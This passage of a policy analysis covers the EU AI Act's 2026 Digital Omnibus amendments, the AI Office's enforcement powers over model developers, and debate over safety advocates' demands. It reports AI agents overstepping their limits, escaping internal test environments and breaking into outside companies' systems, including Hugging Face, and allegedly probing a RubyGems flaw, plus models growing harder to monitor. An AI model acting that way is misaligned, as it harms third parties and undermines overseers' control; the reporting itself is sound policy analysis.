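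This gave companies certainty, but it also guaranteed them the longest delay the Commission had proposed, even if the standards arrive early. The law also does not ensure that the standards will be ready in time. Denmark had wanted guidance on the high-risk rules at least six months before they applied. The final text sets deadlines for some of the guidance but none for the standards, and a recital tells the Commission only to have support in place "in due time".

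Governments and MEPs also reversed some of the Commission's cuts. The Commission had wanted to let companies use sensitive personal data to look for bias where this was "necessary". According to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Council and Parliament restored the tougher test of "strict necessity". The Commission had also wanted to end companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI, and to require governments to encourage such training instead. Estonia suggested that governments should help companies with the duty rather than take it over. The final law keeps a weaker duty, under which companies must support their employees' learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

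The Commission also wanted to drop the EU database registration for AI products that are sold for a sensitive purpose but that the company itself judges not to be high-risk, for instance because they do only a narrow, preparatory task. Legislators kept the registration but shortened the form, so outsiders can still see which companies have exempted themselves.

The new ban on sexual deepfakes began as a Spanish proposal in the Council. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported it with reservations about timing or drafting. Finland did not want to add any bans, because every extra dispute would push the law closer to August 2026. In Parliament, the far-right Patriots for Europe group proposed its own ban on AI that manipulates child abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an account of the amendments by the transport organisation ERTICO. By late March, the Council and Parliament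 had both included a ban on sexual deepfakes in their positions.

### The quarrel over regulated products

The two positions were close, and negotiators expected a deal in late April. They failed to reach one because they disagreed about AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament wanted lighter duties under the AI Act for products such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys.

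IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* quotes the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak, who blamed the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and called the episode "a German EPP coup together with the far right". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, answered that Parliament had voted for a strong mandate to simplify and that the Council needed to show it was serious about cutting bureaucracy.

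Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May that exempted only machinery from direct application of the AI Act. Makers of forklifts and factory robots will follow the machinery law instead, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission must identify by August 2027 where sector laws already give equal protection, and may then limit the AI Act's requirements there. That could remove some of the overlap that medical-device companies had complained about, but they won't know how much until the Commission has finished.

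Parliament approved the law on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

### What changed, and where each rule came from

The new dates below come from the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rule | Old date | New date | Origin |
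|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2021 proposal |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 2021 proposal |
| High-risk rules for AI in machinery | 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028, through the machinery law | 2021 proposal |
| National sandboxes for testing AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | Optional in the 2021 proposal; made compulsory later |
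| Use of sensitive data to check for bias | 2 August 2026, for providers of high-risk systems | 27 July 2026, for many more companies | 2021 proposal; widened in 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale; otherwise unchanged | Added later; the 2021 proposal only made users disclose deepfakes |
| Staff knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 | Weaker duty from 27 July 2026 | Added later |
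| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | New in 2026 |
| AI Office supervision of systems built on a provider's own model | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but with wider powers | Added later |
| Duties on all general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Added later |
| Extra duties on models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Added later |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Added later |

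The long delays applied only to rules that the Commission had drafted in 2021, after a public consultation and an impact assessment. The model rules had neither, but their dates did not change.

For some companies, the postponement of the high-risk rules may be permanent. A system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. This exception doesn't cover systems intended for use by public authorities. Under a recital, selling one unit is enough to protect later units of the same type. If the hiring firm sells its first copy in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it may never have to meet the high-risk requirements for that product. A firm that keeps improving its software will probably lose this protection eventually. The exception already existed, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to use it.

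The delay for marking AI-generated content was much shorter. The Commission had proposed giving existing systems until February 2027, while Parliament wanted November 2026. The compromise was 2 December 2026. Any generator that first went on sale after 1 August 2026 had to mark its output from the start.

### Did anyone try to loosen the model rules?

On the day the Commission published its proposal, CCIA called for narrower rules for general-purpose models, but its statement did not ask to delay them. It welcomed the delay for high-risk systems but said the Omnibus "misses critical opportunities to raise the outdated compute threshold" for models with systemic risk, as Kroet and Genovese reported. It also wanted the EU to change the wording that extends the copyright duties to training outside Europe. France had long disputed the threshold, and Google had long disputed the copyright rule.

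Neither demand made it into the law. Parliament's March announcement of its position did not mention any delay to the model duties. Germany came closest to the relevant clause when it suggested a later deadline for setting up national supervisory structures, a deadline set in the same point of Article 113 as the start date of the model duties. Legislators left that whole point unchanged. Individual governments or MEPs may have wanted further changes, but none reached the final text.

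The Omnibus likely left model developers' duties alone for two reasons. The argument for it was that standards and national authorities were not yet in place, but model developers were not waiting for either because they had the Code of Practice and the AI Office. Their duties were also already in force.

CCIA had a reasonable point about the threshold, which the Code's chairs had also questioned. But the Commission can raise it without a new law, and the Omnibus left this power in place. Adding a change to the threshold to a law that had to pass before August would have put at risk the delay that companies wanted most. Lack of time can't fully explain why legislators left the threshold alone, though, because they found time to add the deepfake ban.

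The amendments made one small change to the model chapter. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. The official reason was that codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. For developers that refused to sign, such as Meta, the change removes one way the Commission might have given the Code more weight.

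### New rules that reach model developers anyway

Several changes elsewhere in the Act affect companies that train models, and the first two could help the hiring firm. Model developers may now use sensitive personal data, such as people's religion, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The firm's American supplier could therefore test whether its model marks down Muslim applicants and correct the model for every customer at once, though the law does not require this.

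The second change concerns the contract between the two companies. Anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the buyer on what information, technical access and other help the buyer will get. The new wording names AI models, and suppliers that break the rule can be fined. But this duty is among the postponed high-risk rules, so until December 2027 the firm will have only the documentation that the model rules already guarantee.

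The deepfake ban also affects how models are trained. It forbids companies to sell a system meant to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, unless the provider has taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The recitals list cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse among those steps. A company that rents someone else's model can filter what users ask for and what comes out, but it can't clean data that another company has already used. The ban formally applies to applications, but an application's legality may depend on how somebody trained the underlying model. This complicates the argument France, Germany and Italy made in 2023 that the risks of AI lie in its applications and not in the technology.

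The AI Office gained the most from the amendments. It is now the only supervisor of most AI systems based on a model developed by the provider or another company in the same group. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would supervise the twelve-person firm's tool. The AI Office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For the systems it supervises, it can inspect business premises, demand access to the software and impose fines. National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and for systems provided by the police, border agencies and banks.

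The Commission estimated that it would need 53 staff for this work, including 15 from its existing workforce, while national authorities would have needed 117 in total. Governments also asked whether the AI Office would be independent enough. The Commission answered that the usual independence requirement does not apply because the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority but is not one. This technical answer does not settle the political question, because the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies are based.

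### How each side judged the result

CCIA was responding to the Commission's first draft when it demanded "bolder" action, and so were consumer groups in their sharpest criticism. Agustín Reyna, the head of the consumer federation BEUC, called the proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". That described the AI part poorly, because the largest developers kept all their duties on models and the delay helped the hiring firm at least as much as it helped Google. Reyna could more justifiably have said that the delay hurt consumers and job applicants. The digital-rights network EDRi's complaint about the missing impact assessment was stronger, because the Commission gave a weak explanation for omitting it.

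Safety advocates had little to object to in how the amendments treated general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) presents the official text with a neutral summary. The Future Society, which had signed the July 2025 letter against delaying the Act, had presumably hoped to keep the original dates for the high-risk rules as well.

Parliament's two lead negotiators described the amendments very differently. During the final debate, Kokalari told entrepreneurs, "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, the Irish liberal who led for the civil liberties committee, said the amendments extended "certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture". The European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, which quotes both, supports McNamara's description because it also says that most of the Act's provisions would start to apply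 on 2 August 2026.

Fewer MEPs voted for the final law than had voted for Parliament's position. They backed the position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and approved the final law in June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Members may have abstained because they thought the cuts went too far or because they wanted deeper ones, so we can't tell from the totals which Parliament would have preferred.

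## How have the model rules been enforced since August 2026?

By early December 2026, the European Commission had used only the mildest of its new powers over model developers, which is to demand information. It had announced no fines and no orders to change or withdraw a model. Its hardest case concerns an incident in July, before the powers took effect, when OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what a developer does before release.

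### What the AI Office can now do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to compel providers to cooperate, after a first year of the model duties in which it could only ask. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its powers in the order the Office is meant to use them.

| Step | What the AI Office can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
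|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | Discuss a provider's practices with its staff | Since 2025 |
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | More than 30 companies from August; more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it and, if necessary, to its source code | None |
| Article 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
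| Article 101 | Fine a provider | None |

The AI Office can evaluate a model if a provider's answers are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, warns it of a systemic risk. Before demanding access or changes, the Office may open a formal dialogue with the provider. If the provider then promises to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. Christoph thinks this could produce results without years of litigation if the promises are specific.

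Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would be more than €9 billion. The percentage is lower than under the GDPR (4 per cent) or the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (6 per cent). But the Commission imposes the AI Act's fines on model providers itself, whereas national authorities enforce the GDPR, and some have been slow.

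The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. Meta can therefore wait until then to bring the Llama models it released in 2024 into compliance. The delay matters less for the most dangerous models, because developers replace their best models quickly and few from before August 2025 are still among the most capable.

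In August 2026, the AI Office opened a channel for companies that build on other developers' models to report those developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The twelve-person firm with the hiring tool can now complain in confidence if its supplier withholds required documentation, and the AI Office can demand the documents. Employees of AI companies have a separate tool for reporting violations.

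### The quarrel over Mythos

A dispute in spring 2026 had shown how little the AI Office could do without these powers. European officials wanted to examine Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong abilities in cyberattack and defence that the company had not released to the general public. In May, LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that the AI Office had held talks with Anthropic but had not obtained access. Anthropic had also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

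George Osborne, a former British finance minister who was leading OpenAI's talks with the Commission, wrote to offer access to the company's own new model, which could also find weaknesses in software. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look more helpful than its rival, so the offer is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had something to hide.

The Commission could only say what would happen once its powers began in August. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it would then make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told MEPs that Anthropic would then come under her office's jurisdiction if it wanted to operate in the EU. Some experts thought access was less urgent than the politicians did. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already using less sophisticated models to find and fix their own weaknesses.

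Anthropic later offered ENISA access to Mythos, as Pisonero Hernández noted in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* before the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. So pressure achieved something, although Anthropic chose which agency got access and when. There is no public record of the AI Office using its power to evaluate Mythos since August.

### The first requests

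The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. Forkast, a trade site, gives the date as 29 August, the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn. But she had already confirmed them to Euractiv three days earlier.

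Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, describes two separate groups of requests, although much of the coverage treated them as a single questionnaire about safety and copyright.

Some developers of the "most advanced" models had to explain how they protect a model from theft by people or by another AI. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen would not name the companies. She said the Commission had left some developers out because it had been in close contact with them for months.

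The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies that had either not published the summary of their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that these companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler describes extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, which is consistent with Euractiv's account.

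Filling in the AI Office's template for a training summary takes no advanced science, and the duty had applied to new models for a year. Yet Euractiv had found that many developers published only sketchy information or none. On the public evidence, the model rule that companies most often neglected was one that authors and artists had wanted. But neglect of the safety duties would be harder for outsiders to see, because most of the paperwork goes only to the AI Office.

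If a company ignores a request, the Commission must send a second one, and can fine the company only if it fails to answer that one too.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation of the models' cybersecurity skills. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's working systems. Other cases soon came to light. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing, and Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies.

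Loss of control is one of the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess, so these incidents look like exactly what the safety rules were for. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers say this exemption covers the tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is "product legislation" built around the moment when a company places something on the market. He said it is hard to apply to a model that has caused harm before then.

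Lawyers had anticipated the problem. Bertuzzi's *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (2025) listed the Act's application during development among the questions troubling companies in April 2025. Two months later, *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warned researchers not to rely too heavily on the exemptions.

The Commission told Soares that the duties on an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act gives this reading some support. It includes duties to assess risks from a model's "development" and to notify the Commission of a model that may still be in training, which would make little sense if the law applied only once a model was released.

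The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which in the Act means planned trials of a product outside the laboratory. OpenAI's test ended on another company's servers, but OpenAI had not planned such a trial.

Much may depend on whether the company sells the model. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If a model is already on the EU market, its provider can hardly claim that all testing of it is pre-release research. A model that a company keeps for its own use is a much harder case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. The Commission seems to have the better argument for models that are on sale or about to be, but only the courts can settle the other cases.

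Even if the duties apply, the strongest remedies are a poor fit, because the AI Office cannot recall a model that nobody has bought. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Gori sees no clear consensus on how the powers apply at that stage. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restrictions among the Act's strongest tools, but he told Soares that a provider could respond to a restriction by saying it had shut the model down and moved to another.

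Pandit would rather have regulators check whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping the promises they made by signing the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they can demand, and suggests limiting a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem. Ordering such limits would be more useful than ordering a recall, because they would apply where the harm occurred.

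The Commission has so far proceeded as if the Act applies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of the report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. That month, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the AI Office's questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

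The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explained that information requests are a preliminary step that may or may not lead to a formal investigation, so "investigating" is a slightly strong word for this stage.

In November the Commission contacted both companies again to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safeguards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

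### What counts as a serious incident?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It did not report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. The other, in May, involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers made it public in September and alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information.

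A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. It is less certain whether OpenAI broke the law, because the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it, and an unsuccessful attempt may not count as a cybersecurity breach under the Code. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI interprets the reporting duty narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident appears to be the worst of OpenAI's known incidents.

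This leaves the company to judge both what its agents did and whether it was serious enough to report. In the RubyGems case, the company and outside researchers disagreed about what the agents had done, and without the researchers the public might never have known there was anything to dispute. The Commission warned developers in early September to take incident reporting seriously. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

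The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of incidents it expects developers to report, including failed attempts and escapes that did no damage. A low reporting threshold would produce many trivial reports, but the AI Office would learn of near misses.

### About forty people

According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told a Polish MEP that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July. The figures may differ because they are from different dates or include different posts. By either count, the unit was less than half the size the chairs of the Code had wanted.

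Officials inside the AI Office have described it as understaffed and too low in the EU's hierarchy to respond to a major crisis, according to an April Politico report cited by LaCasse. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In September, the AI Office was recruiting about 40 more contract staff, including lawyers and technology specialists, according to Forkast. But the Digital Omnibus has also given the office many AI products to supervise, so not all the new staff will work on models.

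Forty people can read safety reports and ask well-informed questions, but they can't repeat every leading developer's tests and will need outside evaluators for much of the work. Christoph warns, as developers did while the Code was being drafted, that few people are qualified to test the most advanced models. Many of them presumably work for the developers.

Because it is short of staff, the Commission depends on what companies write about themselves. That was a central complaint in an open letter that The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French AI safety centre CeSIA sent to EU leaders in November. The MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also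 wanted the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, such as those about training compute and test results.

The demand for verification is the letter's best point, because a regulator that relied on OpenAI's formal reports would not have known about RubyGems. The case for moving quickly to fines is weaker, because only the Commission and the companies know what the answers to the requests contain.

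The Commission had already rejected the idea that it needed new safeguards. In September a spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place", in response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. That answer concerned the Commission's legal powers, but the signatories of the November letter were mainly asking it to use them. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, likewise told Soares that the AI Office could already restrict dangerous models on the EU market but needed "political backing, resources, and technical expertise".

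Enforcement of the Digital Services Act offers a rough comparison. Its main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. It is therefore unremarkable that the AI Act has produced no fines after four months. The Commission has been slower to open a formal case under the AI Act, but it had more staff and experience when it opened the X case, and its legal position on pre-release testing is less secure.

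### Effects on developers and on other laws

The clearest sign that the rules have changed a developer's conduct is OpenAI's report to the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also disclosed the incident publicly, but the Act gave it a reason to tell a European regulator. In mid-September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour faster. The Act may have contributed to this, but so may the embarrassment over RubyGems, public warnings from current and former employees of AI companies, and an agreement the same week among the heads of leading laboratories to do more on safety. The Commission was in contact with OpenAI and others about planned changes to how they align and control their models, which gave it an opportunity to press for more.

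A year after the duties began, the Commission was still asking companies for summaries of their training content. OpenAI and Anthropic had at first supplied documents that the AI Office found inadequate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests a "necessary first step" but said they were not enough to enforce the Act.

Influence on laws elsewhere is harder to demonstrate. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, two months after the Code came out, resembles the Code. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The resemblance is weak evidence of EU influence, because legislators in both places could copy large developers' voluntary safety policies. A previous California bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 before the Code's first draft appeared, already required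 safety plans and incident reports. SB 53 also sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order, rather than the Act's 10^25.

The EU is now trying to spread such rules by diplomacy. After the American midterm elections in November 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weakened President Trump would be less able to resist. Virkkunen was raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of a cross-border incident. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss AI governance with the new Congress, but said it would take time.

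## Did safety advocates ask for too much, too late?

Critics who accuse safety advocates of overreach make four claims: that legislators added the model rules to a nearly finished law, that the advocates' demands went beyond the evidence, that the resulting quarrel turned governments against the whole Act, and that fear of catastrophe drew attention away from fundamental rights. The first claim is largely right, though safety advocates share the blame with most of the others involved. Some of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) July 2023 demands were excessive, but legislators rejected most of those. There is little evidence that the model rules caused the later delays, or that rights groups lost on their main issues because of safety advocates.

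### New rules in a nearly finished law

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the Commission's drafting of the Act, made the procedural complaint in a Swiss newspaper interview in September 2025. According to Silicon Continent, he said the sudden arrival of general-purpose AI had created "enormous time pressure" and fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios". The terms of Parliament and the Commission were about to end, and "everyone was keen to pass a law fast". Legislators therefore added a section on models to a text designed for something else, instead of starting a separate, more careful process. Mazzini now doubts that the EU should regulate AI as a technology at all, and would rather have closed specific gaps in existing law.

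When ChatGPT appeared, the Council was a week from finishing its position, which already contained duties for general-purpose AI. The model rules therefore did not begin as a last-minute reaction, but their upper tier did come late. Negotiators cut its compute threshold to a tenth of the earlier figure in the last days before the deal, and the Commission's impact assessment covered neither figure.

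In slides for a talk in Zurich in August 2025, Mazzini calls the model rules vague, with "essential details left to" the Code. This criticism is fair, since the Act doesn't specify which tests a developer must run. But the slides also suggest that the model rules account for only part of the Act's complexity. The Code, the guidelines on models and the template for training summaries total roughly 100 pages, while the guidelines on banned practices, a category that the Commission itself proposed in 2021, are 135 pages long.

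His objections also go well beyond the model rules. In an interview with the investor Spence, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, Mazzini criticised the ban on sorting people by race or religion from biometric data, because a company might need to detect race to correct a racial bias. He also wanted real exemptions for small firms, and he would now regulate one sector at a time, although his own draft was designed as a single law for all sectors. Erixon, who shares many of Mazzini's worries, also denies that the Act's problems all come from the model rules.

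Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, argues in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the late addition built into the law the assumption that one company trains a model and others build products on it. Developers now often train models on the output of other models. If the twelve-person hiring firm's supplier did that, it could describe the data it used, but it might not know what text the original model had learned from. The firm would then get complete paperwork that didn't explain why the model marks down Muslim applicants. An impact assessment in 2023 might have caught this problem.

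### What the pause letter did in Brussels

In an open letter of 22 March 2023, FLI asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mazzini and other critics cite the letter as the main evidence for their claim that alarm drove the model rules.

The best record of the FLI letter's effect is *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), a reply that twelve MEPs working on the Act published that April. The signatories included both co-rapporteurs and came from five political groups, from the Greens to the conservative ECR. They shared some of FLI's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They accepted what they took to be the core message, that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". They promised to write rules for foundation models into the Act and asked Ursula von der Leyen and President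 Biden to convene a world summit, but they did not endorse the six-month pause.

The letter probably helped put models at the top of the agenda and made cross-party agreement easier, but it can hardly have been the origin of the rules. Parliamentary committees had proposed amendments on general-purpose AI a year earlier, and the negotiators had a full draft article on foundation models by 14 April, barely three weeks after the letter. Much of that article covered data quality, documentation and help for downstream companies, which the letter's warning about losing control of civilisation would not explain.

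In her September 2023 speech to Parliament, von der Leyen warned about human extinction, repeating the words of a May 2023 statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. By the time she spoke, Parliament had already adopted its position on the AI Act.

### Could the rules have waited?

Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS made a friendlier criticism in *EU policymakers*, published in November 2023 while the talks were deadlocked. He called himself a "great fan" of the Act and said the provisions on foundation models met real needs and were competently drafted, but he thought including them was a mistake. He argued that the EU had lost its lead by reopening the text, because China regulated generative AI within weeks and the United States agreed voluntary commitments with developers and then issued an executive order. He also argued that rules invented during trilogues came too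 late for evidence or public participation.

Renda offered three alternatives. Legislators could have told the AI Office to write guidance or rules on cooperation between developers and downstream firms. They could have added "sunrise clauses", which would warn developers that regulation would follow if they kept infringing copyright or withholding information. Or they could have extended the Act's existing provisions on voluntary codes to general-purpose AI, as he and Alex Engler had proposed the year before.

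The AI Office option was the best of these, but its value depends on whether the rules would have been binding. The hiring firm's supplier could have ignored guidance. For the Office to bind developers, legislators would have had to give it that power in the Act and set some limits on it, which would have brought much of the argument about models back into the trilogue. The Council's December 2022 text came close to a workable version, since it left the detail to the Commission and provided for an impact assessment first.

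Later events count against the other two options, a sunrise clause and voluntary codes. A sunrise clause works only if legislators are willing to carry out the threat to regulate. By February 2025 the Commission was cutting red tape and had dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, so a new law on models would have been unlikely to pass. By August 2026 more than 30 companies had still not published a training summary, which the Act required, or answered informal questions about copyright. They are unlikely to have disclosed more under a voluntary code.

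Renda also attributes too much of the delay to the rules on models. Parliament did not settle its position until June 2023. According to the IAPP, police use of facial recognition was already a major obstacle before the November walkout. After the walkout, Parliament's co-rapporteur Dragoș Tudorache described the dispute over models as one of three sticking points. Leaving out models might have saved some months, but it would not have produced a finished law at the start of 2023.

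Risto Uuk defends the late rules as a case of lawmakers adapting to a changing technology. He argued in Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that FLI and others had pointed out the gap in August 2021, that successive Council presidencies then worked on it, and that legislators deliberately left the details to a Code that the EU can revise without amending the law. Uuk works for FLI and, according to his author note, helped shape the provisions he defends.

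His dates are right, but he oversimplifies the history. He describes the Slovenian text of 2021 as an early hint that general-purpose AI needed its own treatment, but doesn't mention that the text exempted it. He also says that Parliament introduced a "dedicated tiered regime" in June 2023, but Parliament's text had one set of duties for foundation models, with extra ones for generative models. The tier for the most capable models took shape in the autumn trilogues and received the least public scrutiny of any part of the law.

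If people had known about the gap since August 2021, as Uuk argues, the institutions had more than two years to assess the costs and benefits of filling it. Yet in July 2023, Brakel and Uuk of FLI urged legislators to regulate general-purpose AI in the Act itself rather than defer it to implementing acts, because ChatGPT had shown how urgent the matter was. That meant rejecting the Council's plan, the only proposal that came with an impact assessment. FLI had a real reason to reject it, since the plan would have delayed the rules, perhaps for years. But the procedural criticism of safety advocates is strongest here.

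### What FLI demanded, and what it got

Brakel and Uuk's July 2023 paper is the clearest statement of what the leading safety group wanted from the final negotiations.

| FLI's demand | Final Act | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| The same duties for every general-purpose system | No; heavier duties only for models with systemic risk | Follows the Act's two tiers |
| "Know your customer" checks throughout a system's life | No | No general duty |
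| Outside inspection and a certificate before release | No | Outside evaluation of some models in the upper tier; no certificate |
| Automatic logs of how a system behaves | Only for high-risk systems | Monitoring after release, upper tier only |
| Access for vetted researchers | No general right | Yes, upper tier only |
| An independent EU agency | Partly; the AI Office belongs to the Commission | – |
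| Information on planned releases | Partly; notice of models that will cross the compute threshold | Safety framework before release |
| No escape for developers that forbid high-risk uses | Yes | – |
| Binding duties in the law itself | Yes | Supplies the detail |

Legislators accepted two of these nine demands outright and two in part. Weaker versions of some others later appeared in the Code. The two that FLI won outright had wide support. The AI Now Institute and its co-signatories had also opposed the escape clause, and rights groups, authors and Parliament all wanted binding duties.

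Certification was the most ambitious demand. FLI wanted accredited auditors to approve every general-purpose system before release, after testing it for dangerous abilities, "unethical behaviours" and risks to society. It pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves accepted the need for independent audits. But a legal certificate, unlike an audit that a company invites, needs a pass mark, and in 2023 nobody had a credible one. The AI Now brief warned that methods for evaluating models were "hotly contested" and that writing narrow ones into law could reduce scrutiny to box-ticking.

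The science moved slowly afterwards. The Irish Times (2026) reported that in late 2025 the Commission hired METR and an American testing company, EquiStamp, to build tools for judging the risks of powerful models. If the regulator was still buying these tools then, auditors certifying every general-purpose system a year or two earlier would have had to rely heavily on guesswork. Asking for outside evaluation without a certificate was more reasonable. In PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Push Back at a Crucial Time*, Uuk said that many of the companies objecting to outside evaluation in the Code already worked with bodies such as the UK's AI Safety Institute.

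FLI's proposed customer checks would have required the hiring firm to tell its supplier what it was building and how it planned to modify the system. The firm would then have faced regular checks, and the supplier could have cut off its access. FLI thought the burden would be small because the checks would affect only "a select number of customers", but the proposed article contained no such limit. FLI also wanted to stop developers from using the checks to gain a competitive advantage, but that would have been difficult to enforce if the supplier sold its own hiring tool.

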